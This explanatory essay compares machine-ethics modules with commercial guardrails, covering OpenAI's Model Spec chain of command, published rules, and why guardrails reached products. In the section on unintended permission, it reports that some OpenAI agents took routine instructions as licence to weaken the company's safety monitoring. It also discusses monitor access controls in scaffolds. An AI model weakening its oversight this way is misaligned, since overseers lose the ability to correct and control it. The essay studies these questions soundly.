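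The most important choices remain political. Somebody has to rank the values. Liao and colleagues expect certification authorities to do this, although users might do it for systems that cannot do much damage. In the 2023 paper, they ask who would buy a device that reported every offence, but the device in the 2018 example comes close to doing that because it ranks legality first. Somebody also has to decide who counts as a stakeholder. The teenager contributes one argument to the family's rules but none of its norms. The order in which people submit their norms can also matter, because a user who has seen everyone else's may gain an unfair advantage. Liao and colleagues leave this kind of fairness to future research.

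### The chain of command

Jiminy ranks stakeholders only as a last resort, whereas OpenAI has its models resolve conflicting instructions mainly by ranking the stakeholders who gave them. This ranking, called the chain of command, is part of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI published the latest version on 29 October 2026. It explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models increasingly need good judgement in situations their instructions do not address. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

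OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes hard rules from defaults. Developers and users can override the defaults but not the hard rules, which mostly prohibit things such as helping to make a bomb. For example, a model should not normally insult people, but it should generally agree if a user asks for a comic "roast". If an online shop tells its agent to refuse refunds after thirty days and a customer tells it to ignore the limit, the agent should follow the shop, because developers rank above users.

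OpenAI does not want its models to pursue the good of humanity on their own initiative. It says that training them to choose which instructions to obey based on its view of what is good for society would mean judging morality on a very broad scale. That worry is reasonable, but a ranking of instructions leaves out people who give none, such as the daughter who has not heard about her father's tablets. Her interests would count only through the Spec's general values, such as care, which includes attention to the people a decision affects.

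In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the October version with its predecessor and found the chain of command basically unchanged. The Spec is still the only source of instructions at the highest level, "root". Under one root-level rule, models must treat the side effects of their actions as real unless explicitly instructed otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation. The rule addresses the kind of mistake that Anthropic's Mythos 5 made about a real programmer. OpenAI also moved the principle of controlling and reporting side effects from root level to user level, where a user can explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regretted this change, though it may make little difference in practice.

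### Who can see the rules and object to them?

Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Spec, and people from several parts of the company approve the final version. Outsiders can read it and send comments but have no vote, though OpenAI says that many changes have come from public feedback. Mowshowitz pointed out in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, which examined an earlier version, that whoever held the top level of the chain could change all the other rules. OpenAI can do this by rewriting the document, while a developer cannot claim that level by writing an instruction. OpenAI revised the document at least twice in the second half of 2026, including a revision on 18 August recorded in its *Model Release Notes* (2026).

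Publishing the rules still helps critics. Mowshowitz could compare two versions line by line and object that OpenAI had treated the removal of "love humanity" as a matter of style. OpenAI also argues that publishing its target for a model's behaviour lets people tell whether what the model does is intended or a mistake.

| Rules | Who can change them | Who can read them |
|---|---|---|
| Model Spec, hard rules | OpenAI | Anyone |
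| Model Spec, defaults | OpenAI, while developers and users can override them for their own purposes | Anyone |
| Anthropic's constitution for Claude | Anthropic | Anyone |
| The shop's instructions to its agent | The shop, within the model company's rules | The shop, unless it publishes them |
| The shop's guardrail policy | The shop or its supplier | The shop or its supplier, unless they publish it |

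Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's constitution puts more emphasis on character and virtue, while the Spec consists of principles and rules of action.

Changing a document like the Spec does not immediately change how a model behaves, because OpenAI has to train its models to follow the revised version. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI acknowledged that its current models did not yet fully follow the October version. A critic who wins a change to the text may therefore have to wait for the models' behaviour to change.

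Guardrail policies are easier to change and often harder for outsiders to see. The shop can raise its £100 refund threshold in a minute, and a customer may never learn that the threshold exists. The Model Spec would not help the customer find out, because it describes the model and not other layers such as monitoring and policy enforcement. Guardrails can be just as easy to suspend. The UK's AI Security Institute had a good reason to switch off the classifiers that block dangerous hacking when it tested Mythos 5, but a business could switch off its guardrails to save money. Few customers would know unless the business had to report it, as Arkin's operators would have to.

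### Permission that nobody meant to give

A clear ranking of instructions doesn't settle what each instruction authorises. In October 2026, ABC News reported that, according to OpenAI, some of the company's agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. For example, a user might be entitled to ask an agent to close unnecessary programs, and the agent might decide that a monitor is one of them. Ranking OpenAI above the user prevents this only if the agent notices the conflict with OpenAI's rules.

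Under the October Spec, a model should support attempts to correct it or shut it down, report signs of compromised oversight, and not use delegation to get round a restriction. But the agent still has to recognise when closing a program would weaken oversight. In Arkin's design, suspending a prohibition took a separate authorisation from two people, so an ordinary order was not enough. A scaffold can apply the same principle by denying the agent access to the monitor's controls and accepting changes only from the people responsible for monitoring. The agent could not then switch off the monitor, even if it misread the user's request.

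## Why ethics modules stayed in laboratories while guardrails were deployed

In *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, Winfield (2025) writes that "there are in fact no real-world ethical robots" and that there probably won't be any for some years. Winfield had built several in a laboratory, and describes machine ethics as basic research by a very small community. Guardrails, by contrast, went into products that reach a huge number of people.

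### What counts as deployment

Whether ethics modules stayed in laboratories depends on what counts as deployment and what counts as ethical. A machine can reasonably be called deployed if it works in ordinary use, for people who are not in an experiment. To count as an explicit ethical agent, it must represent ethical rules or values and reason with them.

Many robots pass only the first test. In *How ethical is your ethical robot?*, a 2015 post on the robotics news site Robohub, Winfield classes a robot that stops when someone walks in front of it, for example, as an implicit ethical agent.

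Self-driving cars are the hardest case. Vishwanath and Slavkovik's *Machine Ethics or AI Alignment?* (2025) classifies them as "functional" moral agents because their vision software assesses dangers while the car plans a route. Wallach and Allen use the term for machines with moderate autonomy that can recognize morally important features and respond acceptably. Counting danger assessment as enough is generous, because software can detect a pedestrian without representing any norm about pedestrians.

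A car that checked its plans against a written version of traffic law would be a better counterexample. Zhong and colleagues list two research systems, one from 2017 based on traffic laws and one from 2022 based on the Highway Code, the British rules of the road. The second system's developers treat legal reasoning as a special case of ethical reasoning. If they are right, a single commercial car with such a layer would prove Winfield wrong, but not if traffic law is just another safety requirement.

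Care robots seem to fit Winfield's statement better. *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) is a joint paper in which each contributor argues separately. In it, Adam Poulsen says that care robots of the time were not moral agents, since they could not work out, for example, that an elderly person needed company. Research has continued, and Zhong and colleagues describe a 2024 elder-care robot that can bend its rules when expert knowledge supports an exception.

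| System | In ordinary use? | Reasons with ethical norms? |
|---|---|---|
| Robot that stops when a person steps in front of it | Yes | No |
| Self-driving car | Yes | Only if traffic law counts and the car reasons with it |
| Winfield's laboratory robots | No | Yes |
| Classifier that blocks dangerous hacking | Yes | Doubtful, since it may return only a label |

By this standard, most guardrails are no more ethical agents than the robot that stops. If an online shop's refund limit counts as a success for ethics layers, so does the emergency stop. The contrast is between explicit ethical reasoning, which has seldom left the laboratory, and simpler checks, which often have.

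### A field in separate clusters

Part of the explanation probably lies in how researchers organised their work. Tolmeijer and colleagues described the field using the sociologist Richard Whitley's scheme, which classifies sciences by how uncertain researchers are about their task and how much they depend on one another. They found high uncertainty in machine ethics, where researchers used different methods, interpreted results differently and disagreed about which problems mattered. With so little common ground, researchers depended heavily on their peers for validation and reputation. They depended on them less for resources, because anyone with a computer could join in.

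The field looked like what Whitley calls a "polycentric oligarchy", in which several groups confirm their own assumptions and have little contact with groups that think differently. One group worked on norms for multi-agent systems, another on translating ethical theories into logic, and a third on machine learning. A company that wanted an ethics module would have had to choose among them with no shared test for comparing their work.

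A working program would also have been hard to get. Tolmeijer and colleagues found that papers rarely included source code, that only about one system in five had a user interface, and that fewer than 17% let users give feedback. Some developers did share code, including those of HERA, the library for testing a case against several ethical principles, which they keep on GitHub. Zhong and colleagues mention other shared resources, including a simulated electricity grid for testing learning agents, but say that many have yet to become popular.

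Nearly three in four of the proposals in the 2020 survey were for machine ethics in general rather than for a particular domain. A hospital needs a system that can handle its own drugs, staff roles and consent forms, and somebody has to add all of that to a general design. Zhong and colleagues found that most approaches were still general in 2025 and recommended dividing the problem by domain. They suggest that medicine attracted more work than most domains because doctors already had established ethical principles.

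By then, researchers who worked with data had begun to build on one another's models and test their systems on existing datasets. But Zhong and colleagues found little collaboration between groups that used different techniques. The formal side of the field is still active. In *Don't fear, the machine ethicists are here*, Scallan (2026) reported on a tutorial at the University of Manchester about formal ethical agents and robots.

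Fragmentation can't be the whole explanation, though. Guardrail researchers also use incompatible designs and tests, and companies deployed guardrails anyway.

### Should anyone build them?

Machine ethicists also disagreed about whether their machines should be built at all. In their 2009 book, Wallach and Allen asked whether there is a moral imperative to try to build ethical robots, and Winfield summarises their answer as a qualified yes.

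*Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (van Wynsberghe and Robbins, 2018) is the best-known attack on machine ethics. It examines the reasons machine ethicists usually give for building artificial moral agents and finds none of them good enough. One is that such agents are inevitable because robots are moving into hospitals, homes and armies. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that a machine can be in a morally charged situation without having a moral role. Their example is Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls and alerts the operator when a caller's breathing and speech suggest a heart attack. The operator still makes the decision, though a life may depend on the call.

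Several contributors to the joint reply by Poulsen and colleagues took up this point. Fabio Fossa argued that if a job requires moral judgement from a person, handing the whole job to an autonomous machine hands over the judgement as well. Ben Byford added that some decisions, such as those of a self-driving car, come too fast for a person to make. Susan and Michael Anderson, who built GenEth, agreed that people should stay involved where the ethics are unsettled. They had called the need for machine ethics inevitable because other people were already building autonomous machines.

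Corti is a good argument for leaving decisions to people when someone is available and has time to think, but it is much less relevant to a robot alone at night with a patient who has fallen.

A second reason was that machines can prevent harm without moral reasoning. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins pointed out that lawn mowers have guards and lift doors have sensors, and nobody proposes giving either moral reasoning. They argued that if the aim is to prevent harm, developers should call the result a safe robot, because calling it moral invites people to believe that it cares about them.

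They also discussed machines that prevent their own misuse. In their example, a couple have been drinking at home, the evening turns violent, and the woman runs to her car, but the engine won't start because a breathalyser detects alcohol. They use the case to show how hard it is to program a machine to judge what counts as misuse. But the breathalyser lock applies one fixed safety rule, as a lift door does, without any moral reasoning, so it is much closer to the safe machine they recommend than to the moral machine they oppose. The story is a good reason to be wary of machines that overrule people, but it also shows why a designer might want a machine that can recognise exceptions.

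Van Wynsberghe and Robbins concluded by calling for a moratorium on selling robots claimed to have ethical reasoning skills, while academics continued to study the issues. Cave, Nyrup and colleagues were less opposed. In *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics*, they thought there were good initial reasons to pursue the field, along with risks that researchers would have to manage.

Miles Brundage had already argued in *Limitations and risks of machine ethics* (2014) that machine ethics could make good behaviour more likely but could not guarantee it. A machine may lack the knowledge or computing power a situation requires. He thought that even a complete technical solution would not ensure good outcomes for society. Tolmeijer and colleagues replied that restricting a machine to one domain would ease some of these limits, since a machine that only manages medication needs to know much less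 about the world. Most of the field had not restricted its machines in this way.

Winfield's view changed more than once. He thought an ethical robot was impossible until 2014, when his group built one. In the 2015 Robohub post, he wrote that explicit ethical agents have "huge potential for good". In *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (Robohub, 2018), he doubted that the benefits outweighed the risks, because someone could easily turn an ethical robot into a harmful one. In the 2019 reply by Poulsen and colleagues, he described his work as scientific research into what machinery a robot needs to behave ethically, and he remained sceptical about using such robots in the world.

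These doubts show that at least one leading builder of ethics modules was not trying to make a product, so it would be unfair to count every module that stayed in a laboratory as a failure. They may not, however, have kept any product off the market.

### Why guardrails spread

Some of the clearest evidence that the leading AI companies use guardrails comes from cases where the guardrails were switched off or could be weakened. The UK's AI Security Institute switched off Anthropic's usual classifiers for its hacking exercises, and OpenAI's agents could weaken the company's safety monitoring only because it was in use. These cases show that two leading companies use guardrails, but not how many smaller businesses do. The reasons that follow are inferred from how ethics modules and guardrails work, and nobody has tested them by asking the buyers.

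One likely reason is that language models needed limits as soon as the public could use them. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins had suggested restricting where an unpredictable machine operates. AlphaGo, for example, may surprise its designers with every move, but it harms nobody because it only plays the board game Go. This approach is of little use for a general assistant, which people buy because it will attempt almost anything. Delphi ran into trouble within days of going online. A company releasing a general assistant needs limits before philosophers agree on a theory, and a list of things to block can provide them.

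Text also gave developers a common interface. Moving Winfield's robots to another building would have meant redoing much of the tracking, mapping and simulation, and most of the other older systems needed a person to prepare their input. Language-model agents already work in text, so a developer can connect the same guard model to a shop's assistant and a bank's in much the same way, though the model may make more mistakes with one than the other.

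The owner's interests may matter even more. Matthias pointed out that Arkin's governor can work against the interests of the army that owns the robots. Many guardrails, by contrast, restrain an agent in ways its owner already wants. A shop, for example, wants limits on its agent because too many refunds cost it money. An ethics module that made the agent fairer to customers might also cost the shop money, so the shop would have much less reason to buy it.

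The law may add to demand for guardrails, but the evidence for this is weaker. Although ShieldAgent can take its rules from the EU AI Act, that does not show that businesses install guardrails to comply with the law.

Finally, guardrail vendors claim only that their products block certain things. This is roughly the modest language that van Wynsberghe and Robbins wanted, and it means vendors don't have to defend the word "ethical", as Winfield and his colleagues did.

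### Borrowed or rediscovered?

A modern gate on tool calls works much like Arkin's governor, but the resemblance is weak evidence that the gate's builders learned from the governor. Computer security has long used gates that check whether a program may open a file, and an engineer could adapt one for language models without having heard of machine ethics.

There are a few documented links between ethics modules and guardrails. GRACE describes itself as an ethical governor, *Mechanical Conscience* acknowledges Arkin as a forerunner, and other researchers have used Delphi to restrain AI systems. In the other direction, the 2026 governor for robot arms uses data from ETHICS, which was designed as a benchmark for learning algorithms. Some of this exchange was probably easier because labelled sentences are simpler to reuse than a robot's control program.

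Vishwanath and Slavkovik describe machine ethics and AI alignment, the research that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, as disparate fields that meet in places. Machine ethicists mostly start from moral philosophy and try to build its theories into agents. Alignment researchers tend to avoid choosing a theory, because philosophers have never agreed on one, and look for principles that people with different values could accept. Training on human feedback fits this approach. Delphi and MACHIAVELLI, the text-adventure benchmark, belong partly to both fields, and Vishwanath and Slavkovik report criticism of both projects for thin philosophical foundations.

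Reference lists show some contact between alignment research and machine ethics. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey with more than 540 references, cites the book *Programming Machine Ethics*. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) cites the survey by Tolmeijer and colleagues. A citation may show only that somebody knew the work existed. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) is better evidence, because it discusses the top-down and bottom-up approaches and argues that value alignment has to address what counts as ethical reasoning. It also notes that "values" can mean either what people prefer or what is right, and that machines would have to learn the two in different ways.

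Machine ethics researchers have also worked on alignment. While in a machine ethics research group in Germany, Baum (2025) proposed a classification of alignment in *Disentangling AI Alignment* and thanked Felix Jahn, one of GRACE's developers, for comments.

Written norms also reached products through training, a route that early machine ethicists did not emphasise. According to the forum post *Constitutional AI Alignment*, Anthropic published a constitution of about 22,000 words for its model Claude in January 2026. Anthropic uses it in training, so the norms shape the model itself and no separate module applies them. This resembles the hybrid approach that Allen, Smit and Wallach described in 2005, but Anthropic could have arrived at it independently.

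In *Desired behaviors*, Schwerzmann and Campolo (2025) see alignment as developing its own ethics, in which engineers steer models away from undesired behaviour. They argue that this focus on control weakens people's ability to make more substantive ethical judgements and to decide politically how to live with AI.

This evidence doesn't show what the builders of commercial guardrails had read. Most of the links run between machine ethics and alignment research, and a company's engineers may have followed neither. Engineers seem more likely to have rediscovered the simplest gates independently, with some help from computer security, but those who call their systems governors clearly took the idea from machine ethics. Tracing the other cases would require checking the reference lists of guardrail papers and interviewing the engineers.
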